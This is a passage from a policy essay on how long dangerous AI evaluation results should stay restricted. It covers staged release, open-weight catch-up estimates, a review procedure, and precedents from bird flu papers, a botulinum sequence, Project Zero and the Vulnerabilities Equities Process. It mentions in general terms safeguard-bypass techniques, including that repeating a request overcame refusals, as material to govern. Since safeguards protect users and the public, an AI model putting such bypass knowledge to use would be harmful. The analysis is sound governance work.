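| Classification affirmed | 7 | 38 |

ISCAP released more information than the agency had in 26 of the 33 cases. This is strong evidence that agencies keep some information secret for too long, especially because most of the panel's members represent departments that classify information themselves and have no obvious motive to be reckless.

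The 79 percent figure comes from a selected set of appeals, so it does not show that 79 percent of classified information should be public. People choose which refusals to appeal, and experienced researchers are good at spotting weak ones. A small group of them files most of the appeals, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024). ISCAP also chooses which appeals to decide first rather than taking them in the order they arrive.

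This selection can make agencies appear to be wrong much more often than they are. Suppose agencies withhold 10,000 documents, 1,000 of which should be public. Researchers appeal 20 of those 1,000, but only 5 of the 9,000 that deserve protection. If the panel decides every case correctly, it will release 20 of the 25 documents, or 80 percent, although agencies were wrong about only 10 percent of the documents they withheld.

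The 2024 sample is also small and uneven. One appeal, about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, supplied 18 of the 33 documents. Another led to the release of records about American involvement in Laos in 1961. With records this old, the agency may have been right to protect them when it first refused the request and wrong only by the time ISCAP looked at them. The agency's failure would then be that it didn't review its decision, not that the decision was bad at the start.

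The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2004* gives broader but older figures from an earlier stage of the process. In fiscal year 2004, agencies reviewing requests for the first time declassified 224,342 pages in full and 64,443 in part, and withheld 15,590. About 74 percent of the pages were declassified in full without an appeal. Agencies were evidently willing to release most of what people asked for, but much of it had stayed classified until somebody asked. Requesters choose what to ask for, so this figure cannot measure over-classification across the whole government either.

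Error rates also need careful interpretation. Inspectors found mistakes in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents they examined in fiscal year 2024. Some had the wrong duration, but the most common mistake was a missing list of sources, which is unrelated to whether the contents deserved protection.

ISCAP's decisions can at least guide later cases. LLRX recommended in 2024 that agencies treat them as precedents, and the August 2026 notice requires agencies to update their classification guides to reflect them. If the panel releases a type of AI evaluation result, agencies will have to consider that decision when they handle similar results.

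### Releasing a result in steps

An official who can only keep a result secret or publish it will tend to wait until even the most dangerous reader could no longer do harm with it. Everyone else has to wait too, including engineers who could have used the result safely years earlier. Downgrading the result to a lower level of restriction lets these engineers see it before it is safe to publish.

The United States once downgraded classified information automatically. Under President Nixon's 1972 classification order, Top Secret information ordinarily became Secret at the end of the second full calendar year after the year it was created, Confidential at the end of the fourth, and unclassified at the end of the tenth. The current order lets officials downgrade information but sets no timetable for doing so.

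The Forum's tiers could support a faster one. For the laboratory's report on the bypassed safeguards, the steps might be as follows:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| December 1, 2026 | The developer and responsible officials receive the full report, and the trusted network learns that an unnamed model has a weakness |
| April 1, 2027 | After the repair, the network receives a general description of the method so that other developers can check their models |
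| December 1, 2027 | The network receives the full method, and the public receives the scores and a summary |
| December 1, 2028 | The public receives the rest, apart from passages that would still help someone attack another model |

The laboratory can also use what it learns after each step to decide on the next. If three other developers discover in the summer of 2027 that the method works on their models, the laboratory can postpone the December release. It can also ask the few dozen named readers to return their copies and keep quiet, though some may already have leaked them. If it had published everything in April, it could not have taken the report back.

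Each step adds readers who could leak the results, and outsiders may infer from a visible change of tier that the developer has fixed something. The extra work of making four decisions instead of one is also a serious drawback in a system that already can't keep up. The steps should therefore happen by default on the chosen dates, so that officials have to act only when they want to stop one.

Unlike other details, the few that could help someone cause mass casualties should stay restricted if an official misses their review date. The missed review should go automatically to someone outside the agency who can order the agency to complete it.

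## Reassessing hazards that fade, persist or grow

A release date is a guess about how long information will stay dangerous. The guess can turn out wrong if, after the test, someone repairs the flaw, publishes the same discovery or builds a better model. Whoever holds the result therefore has to reassess the hazard before the restriction ends.

### What changes the hazard

A repair is the simplest reason for a hazard to fade. A developer that runs its model as an online service can block a technique for every user at once. But if the model can exploit a flaw in hospital software, the danger lasts until the hospitals install the patch. A repair may also stop the exact technique described in the evaluation report but leave a close variant working.

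Better defences reduce the hazard even if nobody fixes the original flaw. A method that succeeded on a practice network with no human defenders may fail against a company that has since started monitoring its network properly.

Keeping a result secret is less useful once someone else has published it in the same detail, because an attacker can read the other source. If a technique has only appeared in a forum post, among thousands of other unproven claims, an official report would still help an attacker by confirming that it works.

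Some hazards persist because nobody can repair them. If a method works on an open-weight model, people can keep using it on the copies they have already downloaded. A restriction that is meant to end when the hazard is repaired therefore needs a second condition for ending it.

A hazard can also grow after the report is written. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Many months after its release, researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to work through problems step by step. Any earlier finding that it lacked an ability might have been wrong by then, although the model was the same. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a model might use later models as tools, and that society may prove less resilient than the testers assumed.

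It is harder to foresee how a result will combine with other findings. For example, the model discussed earlier completed all but one stage of a simulated intrusion. Its transcript may look fairly safe while no available tool can do the missing stage. If another company releases such a tool, an attacker could get the rest of the attack from the old transcript.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

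Many of these changes depend on how soon anyone can download a model as capable as the one in the report. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measures the gap with an index of general ability that combines many benchmarks. The average gap on this index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

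In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

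The cyber gap may have grown again since then. AISI warned that it could not tell from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The British and American institutes later tested the open-weight model Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Barry's later estimate for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the newer GLM-5.3.

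Individual releases vary more than these averages suggest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on a general index when its weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. But it notes that private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

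Suppose a developer releases a closed model on December 1, 2026. An open-weight model might match it on February 3, 2027 if the lag is 64 days, April 1 if it is four months, or July 1 if it is seven. An official who uses the average lag to set a release date for the evaluation results could easily be off by three months. It is better to use the average to schedule a review, and then test the open-weight models available at that time.

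AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. An institute that keeps a cyber finding from defenders for six months may use up all of that time. This is a reason to share the finding with them early, even if the public has to wait.

### Why a score and a method age differently

Once anyone can download a model with a given capability, hiding an older model's score achieves little, because a competent attacker can run the open-weight model and see what it does. Releasing the score may still help the public judge whether the developer's earlier decisions were sensible.

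A method may become more dangerous for the same reason. Suppose a tester finds a way of combining tools that makes a closed model much better at intrusion. While only closed models are strong enough to benefit from the method, their developers can watch for it and ban people who use it. Once a comparable open-weight model is released, someone can use the method on a private computer where no developer can see it.

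| Part of the result | While only closed models have the capability | After an open-weight model matches them |
|---|---|---|
| Score | May reveal that an attack has become possible | Reveals little that an attacker could not measure |
| Way past safeguards | Useful until the developer blocks it | Often adds little, because users can remove the safeguards |
| Elicitation method | Developers can monitor and limit its use | May strengthen copies that nobody can monitor |
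| Flaw found in other software | Dangerous until people install the patch | Still depends on the patch, but more people may be able to exploit it |

Some methods, however, do not become more dangerous. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal. A method for bypassing refusals is therefore much less useful to an attacker than one that makes the model more capable. Reviewers should assess each part of a report separately. The same review might make the scores public and move the elicitation method to a more restricted tier.

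### Why waiting can be worth its cost

An official cannot make a result secret again after publishing it, so there is value in waiting when the official may learn something useful in the meantime. But waiting can also do harm, for example if a hospital suffers an attack in March that it could have stopped with a finding published only in September.

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that publication brings a benefit of 4 in each of two half-years and causes harm of 10 in the first. In the second, there is a 70 percent chance that the hazard has faded and the harm is 0, and a 30 percent chance that the harm is still 10, so the expected harm is 3. The official can publish now, never publish, publish automatically after six months, or hold a review after six months and publish only if the hazard has gone.

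| Choice | Calculation | Expected value | If a faded hazard may revive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 4 + 4 − 10 − 3 | −5 | −6.4 |
| Never publish | No benefit or harm | 0 | 0 |
| Publish automatically after six months | 4 − 3 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Publish after an accurate review | 0.7 × 4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |

The review does best because it prevents publication in the 30 percent of cases where harm would exceed benefit. Publishing immediately would do better only if the benefit were above 10 per half-year, which is more than the harm.

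The last column adds a 5 percent chance that a faded hazard revives after publication and causes a loss of 40, perhaps because a new tool makes an obsolete method work again. The added expected loss is 0.7 × 0.05 × 40, or 1.4, which makes automatic release worse than permanent secrecy. Even an accurate review cannot avoid this loss, because the hazard is gone when the review takes place.

A 0.5 percent chance of a harm of 400 would produce the same loss of 1.4. For the most severe hazards, the choice can therefore depend on a probability too small for anyone to estimate well. If the harm is 40, automatic release is better than permanent secrecy only when the chance of revival is below about 3.6 percent. An accurate review is better than permanent secrecy when that chance is as high as 10 percent.

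### What happens when reviewers make mistakes

Real reviews cost money and sometimes reach the wrong decision. The values in the next table include the cost of the review and assume that reviewers are wrong equally often about faded and dangerous results. Automatic release is still worth +1 without revival and −0.4 with it.

| Error rate | Cost of review | Value without revival | Best choice | Value with revival | Best choice |
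|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +2.34 | Review | +1.08 | Review |
| 20% | 0.5 | +1.38 | Review | +0.26 | Review |
| 20% | 1 | +0.88 | Automatic release | −0.24 | Never publish |
| 40% | 0 | +0.96 | Automatic release | +0.12 | Review |

A poor review can still be worthwhile if it takes few resources, but one that takes many has to be fairly accurate. Which mistakes matter more depends on the chance that a faded hazard revives. Without revival, wrongly withholding 10 percent of faded results causes a loss of 0.28, while wrongly releasing 10 percent of dangerous ones causes a loss of 0.18. With revival, the loss from wrongly withholding results falls to 0.14 because publication is worth less, and withholding becomes the less harmful mistake.

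If only one in three reviews takes place and the other results stay secret, an accurate review without revival is worth about 0.9, slightly less than automatic release. Backlogs in government declassification make this a realistic concern. A missed review should therefore lead to release for most results, but not for the few that could help someone cause mass casualties.

Sharing the result with vetted defenders adds further benefit. Suppose they can get half the benefit, 2 per half-year, without leaking anything. Sharing immediately and holding an accurate review after six months then yields 2 in the first half-year and 3.4 in the second, a total of 5.4 without revival. The 3.4 includes a benefit of 2 in the 30 percent of cases where the result stays restricted. Under these assumptions, early restricted sharing adds almost as much as the review itself.

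These numbers are invented, and an official should not claim to know them for a real result. They help identify which uncertainty would change the decision. If the decision depends mainly on whether the method works on open-weight models, that should be tested first.

### A procedure for reassessment

ECAISA, the code of research conduct in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, has a procedure for approving restrictions that can be extended to reviewing them:

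1. When the committee approves a restriction, it sets a review date no more than six months away. It also lists events that would bring the review forward, including signs of growing danger as well as repairs.
2. Before the review, testers gather fresh evidence on each part of the result.
3. The committee fills in ECAISA's five-part form again without copying the old answers. It then lowers, keeps or raises the tier of each part.
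4. The committee updates the public log.
5. People who object can appeal before any release takes effect.
6. On the day of publication, a named person checks for new developments and can stop the release.

Six months is a reasonable limit because open-weight models often catch up in about that time. An earlier review should follow events such as an open-weight release that matches the tested model, a new elicitation technique, or a related finding from another laboratory. The committee has to assign someone to watch for these events because people outside may not know that the restricted result exists.

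ECAISA requires the committee to complete all five parts of the form and treats a missing part as a reason to refuse the restriction. The review should apply the same rule when deciding whether to continue a restriction. If the committee can no longer say who might misuse the material and how, it has no good reason to withhold it.

### Evidence that a hazard has changed

Developers may be too quick to say that a danger has passed when they want to publish a flattering result, and too slow when the result is embarrassing. The committee should therefore ask for evidence that someone else can check.

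| Claim | Evidence to require | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has repaired the flaw | An independent test with the original technique and close variants | Testing only the exact prompts in the report |
| Defenders are protected | The share of affected systems that have installed the patch | Assuming that everyone installs a patch when it comes out |
| Someone has already published it | A comparison of the details in both versions | Treating a brief mention as full publication |
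| Open-weight models have caught up | The same test on current open-weight models | Relying on the average lag |
| An old method no longer works | A test with current models, tools and elicitation | Testing only the model in the original report |

Negative findings need particular care because weak elicitation can hide an ability. AISI said it had probably slightly underestimated open-weight models for this reason.

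### Who should review, and who can appeal

ECAISA's committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company's own safety team can take the expert's place if the knowledge is proprietary, but claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk still need a named external reviewer. ECAISA requires a standing board with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical research, for claims used to justify deploying a model. Many dangerous capability evaluations would need such a board, because developers use them to decide whether to release a model.

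The lead researcher knows the evidence best but may want to publish it or hide a mistake, so it would be better for the researcher to answer the committee's questions without voting. The committee should include someone who defends the systems at risk, since that person can say what early access would achieve. If the result is classified, the committee can only advise the official with the power to declassify it.

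Anyone can challenge a restriction through a public correction channel by arguing that it is too broad, that the committee lacked independence, or that the restriction has continued past its review date. A second committee then considers the challenge, and at least half of its members must be new. The other half could be people who approved the restriction, so a divided committee might leave it in place. It would be better to require a majority of new members. The second committee also needs a deadline, which ECAISA does not set.

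The challenger usually cannot read the restricted material, so the new panel has to examine it on the challenger's behalf. The panel should publish its answer to each objection, even if it can give its reasons only in general terms.

ECAISA lets people appeal a restriction but not a release. Because publication cannot be reversed, it should follow a short waiting period in which a committee member or affected developer can object. Two weeks would often be enough to test a specific concern. A vague fear that someone might misuse the result should not be enough to delay publication.

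### Raising a restriction again

ECAISA also has no step for moving material back to a stricter tier. Suppose a laboratory has shared a method for bypassing one model's safeguards with several developers and plans to publish it in December. In October, it discovers that part of the method makes a new open-weight model much better at intrusion. The laboratory needs to stop the publication and limit who can see that part, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

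Any committee member should be able to freeze a release for up to 14 days. During that time, the committee repeats the test and completes a new form. If it agrees that the hazard has grown, it raises the tier, closes accounts whose holders no longer need access, and asks readers to return their copies. If it does not agree by then, the freeze ends. Another freeze should require new evidence and a different member's approval. Otherwise, a company could postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.

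This works only while the holder knows who has read the material, and even then it cannot restore complete secrecy. If two findings are dangerous together and one is already public, the holder can restrict only the other.

A sudden change in the public log could draw attention to the danger. The committee can reduce this risk by updating the whole log on a fixed date each month, so that urgent changes do not stand out. If developers and defenders need to act, the committee should tell them privately at once.

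Nobody yet knows how well ECAISA would work in practice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls the code a proposal rather than a validated intervention. In its trial, researchers scored eight published papers against the code, and a second person scored three of them. The trial did not test the committee, the public log or the appeals process.

### Testing the procedure on an unlisted hazard

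In November 2026, Anthropic's unreleased models found a new theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which protects data with mathematical problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. The result fits poorly into the usual lists of dangerous capabilities because it was a mathematical argument rather than a weakness in an AI model. The hazard, if there was one, was a loss of confidence in two encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which no single company could repair.

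Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published four papers on November 30. It said the method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption*, 2026). Independent researchers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The result still lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the kind of lattice behind both standards, while the other three papers raised its confidence in another kind.

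Applied before publication, ECAISA's form might have looked like this:

| Part of the form | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse it, and how | A state could record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later |
| Likelihood and size of harm | Enormous if the attack became practical, but no foreseeable computer could run it |
| Whether redaction or controlled access would help | Redaction would remove the proof that reviewers need, but selected cryptographers could read it in confidence |
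| Disclosure level | Controlled access during the checks, then public |
| When to review | When the cryptographers decide whether the attack extends to keys in use, or after 30 days |

The form works well here because it covers possible harm rather than a fixed list of subjects. Following it leads to roughly what Anthropic did. The committee would be harder to staff, since an ordinary AI safety board is unlikely to include a specialist in lattices. It would need a list of experts in many fields to call at short notice.

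The public log would cause more trouble. Xinhua's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) reports that a group of 21 leading cryptographers suddenly appeared online on November 29, offering to review discoveries and advise on disclosure. Many had attended a closed workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology earlier that month. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* reported that a placeholder for a "forthcoming statement" on the group's website added to the speculation. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a different and very widely used encryption method.

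If ECAISA's log had named several lattice specialists as approvers of a restriction, readers could have guessed the subject in the same way. Naming a standing committee with members from many fields would reveal less, if the committee consulted specialists without naming them until the restriction ended.

Anthropic could also have calmed the rumours by announcing early that it knew of no threat to encryption in use. This would have been true and easy to understand. But if developers routinely made such statements about harmless discoveries, their silence about a later discovery would suggest that it was dangerous.

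Toby Murray, a computer security professor at the University of Melbourne, thought there was little reason to keep the result secret for so long, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. His criticism is fair if Anthropic already knew the attack was impractical, but a short delay was sensible if it was still testing whether the attack could be extended to real keys. A recorded review date and a log of completed checks would let outsiders determine afterward which was true.

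Anthropic cannot withdraw the papers if somebody later turns the idea into a practical attack, so any response would have to come from better encryption. NPR reported that a fairly simple change could protect closely related methods. The review group recommended combining different kinds of encryption and designing systems so that engineers can replace one quickly.

The group also asked AI developers to report which attacks they had tried, which systems had withstood them, and how much computing power and research effort they had spent. Later reviewers could use those records to decide which attacks to retry with a stronger model. Attackers could also use them, so developers should send records of nearly successful attacks to reviewers first.

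## How later release worked in biology and software security

ECAISA's trial did not test its committee or appeals process. But biologists and software researchers have had to withhold dangerous findings and decide later whether to release them. Some of their release rules worked well, and others failed for reasons that would apply equally to AI evaluations.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. Both journals consulted the US National Science Advisory Board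 for Biosecurity (NSABB).

The board reviewed the papers in October and announced its advice in December, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Its members voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only if the information needed to repeat the experiments was removed. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, their main reason was that the security risk outweighed the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds. The board could only advise, so the journals and authors still had to decide. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld the results of an approved, publicly funded project for security reasons after the researchers had submitted them.

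The board wanted something like an access tier, in which the public would read the conclusions and authorized researchers would receive the full methods. Its chair said the board did not intend to withhold the details from people with a legitimate need to know (*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). Scientists who monitored bird flu in affected countries clearly had such a need, because they would have to recognize dangerous mutations that appeared in nature.

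But nobody had a system for delivering the papers to these readers. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, vet them, bind them to secrecy and keep the list up to date. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on." In the United States, President Reagan's 1985 directive left classification as the main way to restrict the work, which would have shut out many of the foreign scientists who needed the details. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

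In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the board to consider revised versions of both papers, which had more information about how the viruses spread. At the end of March, the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

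The board reached a consensus that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Berns added that the board had also been unable to make redaction work. If the new evidence was decisive, the review worked as intended. But if the board gave up on restricting the papers because nobody could deliver them to selected readers, the hazard may have been as large in March as it was in December. How much each reason counted is unclear, though the six votes against publishing Fouchier's paper suggest that the new evidence did not satisfy everyone.

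Flu researchers misjudged how long a pause in some of their own experiments would last. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop them for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. They had set an end date but no test of whether the pause had achieved its purpose.

An AI elicitation method that evaluators in many countries need could cause the same difficulty. An institute that wants to restrict such a method should first decide who may read it, sign agreements with those readers and set up a secure way to send it. Otherwise the institute may have to choose, as the board did, between publishing to everyone and sharing with almost nobody.

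### The botulinum sequence

In 2013, researchers in California reported a new botulinum toxin from an infant with botulism. Existing antitoxins, including one belonging to the US Army, had failed to neutralize it in tests, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*. Researchers normally publish a new toxin's genetic sequence. After consulting government agencies, this team published its findings but withheld the sequence until there was an effective treatment.

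Later tests by other scientists showed that existing antitoxins did work against the toxin, though less efficiently than against familiar ones. The sequence became public within about two years of the first report. The toxin also turned out to be a hybrid of known types, so many scientists stopped calling it a new type.

Scientists could test this release condition because it concerned one toxin and one kind of remedy. A laboratory with a sample could use a standard test to check whether an antitoxin neutralized the toxin, and another laboratory could repeat the test. Scientists did not have to guess what a terrorist might do, and they could announce the result without publishing the sequence.

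The condition still left some room for argument, because an antitoxin that works only in very large doses may be of little use in an emergency. Whoever writes such a condition should therefore specify how well the remedy has to work. For example, if the result is a technique that bypasses an AI model's safeguards, the condition might be that an independent tester succeeds no more than five times in 500 attempts using the original technique and its close variants.

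The researchers had foreseen that a working treatment would make release safer, but not that the treatment already existed. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* reports that the first team's research antitoxin failed even at high doses, while a later combination succeeded at lower ones. The restriction therefore rested partly on a negative test result that was later overturned, much as better elicitation may overturn a finding that an AI model lacks a capability.

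Secrecy also made the claim harder to check. *Genomes, neurotoxins and biology of Clostridium botulinum Group I and Group II*, a scientific review, listed the toxin as a recently identified type that "remains to be verified." While the sequence was secret, most outside scientists could not compare it with those of known toxins. When a restriction on an AI result depends on there being no defence, the holder should immediately ask an independent laboratory to look for one rather than wait for the first scheduled review.

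### Fixed deadlines for software flaws

Software researchers usually handle a new flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder privately tells the vendor, gives it time to release a patch, and then publishes the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, sets one of the best-known disclosure deadlines.

Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch for a reported flaw. If it meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days for users to install the patch before publishing the details. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes immediately, unless the vendor can finish the patch within a 14-day grace period. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days, and the grace period is three.

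| What happens after Project Zero reports the flaw | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| The vendor releases a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
| The vendor gets a grace period and releases a patch on day 100 | Day 120 |
| The vendor has no patch by day 90 and gets no grace period | Day 90 |
| Attackers are using the flaw, and the vendor releases a patch on day 5 | Day 35 |
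| Attackers are using the flaw, and the vendor has no patch by day 7 and gets no grace period | Day 7 |

Project Zero states its 90-day deadline in its first message to the vendor (Google Project Zero, 2019), so the vendor knows from the start what will happen and Project Zero does not have to make a difficult decision on day 90. The policy also rewards vendors for patching before the deadline. If a vendor releases a patch on day 89, Project Zero withholds the details until day 119.

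Project Zero's policy is the only one of these precedents in which the people restricting the information foresaw almost everything that might end the restriction. They expected most vendors to release a patch and decided in advance what to do about those that didn't. The drawback is that attackers may learn of a flaw before users can fix it. Project Zero accepts this risk because vendors might otherwise delay indefinitely while attackers found the flaw themselves.

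The same arrangement makes sense for a hosted AI model but much less for an open-weight one, because there is little use in pressing a developer with a deadline if it cannot make the repair.

### When a government keeps a flaw

A government that finds a software flaw may prefer to use it for spying. In the United States, agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to weigh that use against the public's interest in a patch and decide whether to tell the vendor about the flaw or keep it secret.

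The government published the current rules in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack showed that secrecy could fail badly. Someone had leaked flaws in Microsoft software that the National Security Agency had kept secret, which let far more people use them. Attackers then used them to spread ransomware in more than 150 countries, disrupting Britain's National Health Service (The Washington Times, 2017). Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it.

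Under the 2017 rules, agencies that decide to withhold a flaw must reconsider that decision after a year. A later statute, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the Director of National Intelligence to report to Congress every year. The public part gives the number of flaws the government disclosed and how many of those it knows have been patched. The number of flaws agencies submitted for review and the number excluded from the process stay classified.

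For 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, ten of which had gone through the process in earlier years. Reconsideration therefore sometimes leads to release, but outsiders cannot tell how often because they don't know how many flaws were reconsidered. Ten releases would suggest a demanding review if 20 flaws were reconsidered, but a formality if 1,000 were. Some of the agencies that take part in the process also want to use the flaws.

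An AI institute might withhold a way past a model's safeguards for similar reasons, if its government wanted to use the technique. Executive Order 14409 has no equivalent of the VEP's yearly reconsideration, and adding one for classified AI assessments would be an improvement. The institute should also publish how many restrictions it reviewed each year and how many it kept, which would reveal very little about any particular model.

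### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else finds it. Two studies estimated how often others find the same flaw, and their results differed widely.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied about 200 software flaws from a private group that had developed working attacks for them. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 serious flaws reported in open-source software such as the Chrome browser and the Android operating system.

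| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone publicly discloses a flaw that the private group already has | Two separate parties report the same flaw to the vendor |
| Rediscovered within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rediscovered within a year | 5.7% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

Of 100 secret flaws, then, other people would find about six in a year at RAND's rate, and about 22 at the Android rate.

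Part of the gap arises because the two studies covered different kinds of flaw. A skilled group had chosen the flaws in RAND's study for their usefulness in attacks, and it may have used different techniques from the researchers who report flaws to vendors. Herr and colleagues included any serious reported flaw, whether or not an attacker could easily use it. In addition, about 60 percent of the flaws in RAND's study were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's.

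The studies also missed different discoveries. If a foreign intelligence agency found one of RAND's flaws and kept quiet, the flaw would still count as undiscovered. The blogger hboeck considered RAND's estimate of 5.7 percent impossible to justify because nobody knows what every other group holds. This is a serious objection to using the figure as the chance that an adversary has found a flaw, but it is more defensible as the rate at which flaws became public.

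Herr and colleagues could see duplicate reports only until the vendor released a patch, because few people report a flaw after that. This probably made their estimate too low, although anyone who reported the same flaw twice under different names could have made it too high. An earlier version of their paper overstated the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points, partly because it counted duplicates from Google's automated testing system.

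The choice between these estimates affects how often to review a secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last a long time, an honest VEP would seldom disclose anything from the National Security Agency's stock. But more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report, so a review after a year would come too late for most of them.

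RAND also found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret. The average was 6.9 years, but a quarter of the flaws stayed secret for less than about 18 months and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. An official who has to choose a single release date at the start is therefore mostly guessing, which is a strong argument for regular reviews even if RAND's exact figures are too low.

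### What AI has changed about deadlines

Both sets of rediscovery figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from a time when people and simpler automated tools searched for flaws. Many people using the same AI model to examine the same program are likely to find many of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about the automated testing tools of 2017. Criminals are also more likely to use a tool that is widely available.

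A finder who used a public model should therefore assume that others can soon repeat the discovery. If only a restricted model can find the flaw, the finder may have longer, but perhaps only until an open-weight model catches up. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, which is much shorter than the VEP's one-year interval.

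AI may also shorten the time between finding a flaw and using it. RAND put the median time to develop a working attack at 22 days. An attacker can compare a patched program with the old version to see what the vendor changed, and a capable model could do this much faster. The 30 days Project Zero allows for installing a patch may then protect fewer people than before.

Despite these pressures, neither Project Zero nor Anthropic has yet shortened its standard deadlines. In July 2025, Project Zero kept its 90-day and 30-day periods but began a trial in which it publicly announces the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). Big Sleep, a collaboration between Project Zero and Google DeepMind, joined the trial. Anthropic's 135-day limit for its cryptographic commitments is longer than Project Zero's combined 120 days.

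The deadlines have not shortened, probably because finding flaws faster does not make repairs faster. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can fix 50 flaws in 90 days. If someone uses an AI system to find 200 flaws, reports them all at once and follows the usual 90-day deadline, the details of 150 unfixed flaws will become public. A 45-day deadline would raise that to about 175. The finder would do better to report the worst flaws first, spread out the rest and include proposed patches.

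Early notice has its own risks. Willis told iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* that the change would not help attackers, because Project Zero would withhold technical details until the deadline. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2017 rediscovery study, had mixed feelings about the change (Schneier, 2025, in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Willis's reassurance is convincing for a large product such as Windows, where attackers already know there are flaws to find. It is less convincing for a small program that few people have examined, because an attacker with a capable AI model could search the whole program with little effort once Project Zero named it.

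The trial is also relevant to whether to announce an unrepaired weakness in an AI model, as ECAISA would and the Frontier Model Forum would not. Project Zero's approach is closer to ECAISA's. It applies to every flaw, so a notice does not mean that the flaw is unusually serious. But there are far fewer leading AI models than software products, so a notice naming one would attract more attackers. An AI institute could start by announcing only that it had reported a weakness to a developer, and the deadline.

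### A capability with no patch or antitoxin

A patch fixes one flaw, and an antitoxin neutralizes one toxin. No comparable fix exists for a model that is good at planning cyberattacks, because an attacker can use its general ability in many ways. This is the most serious reason to doubt that these precedents apply to AI.

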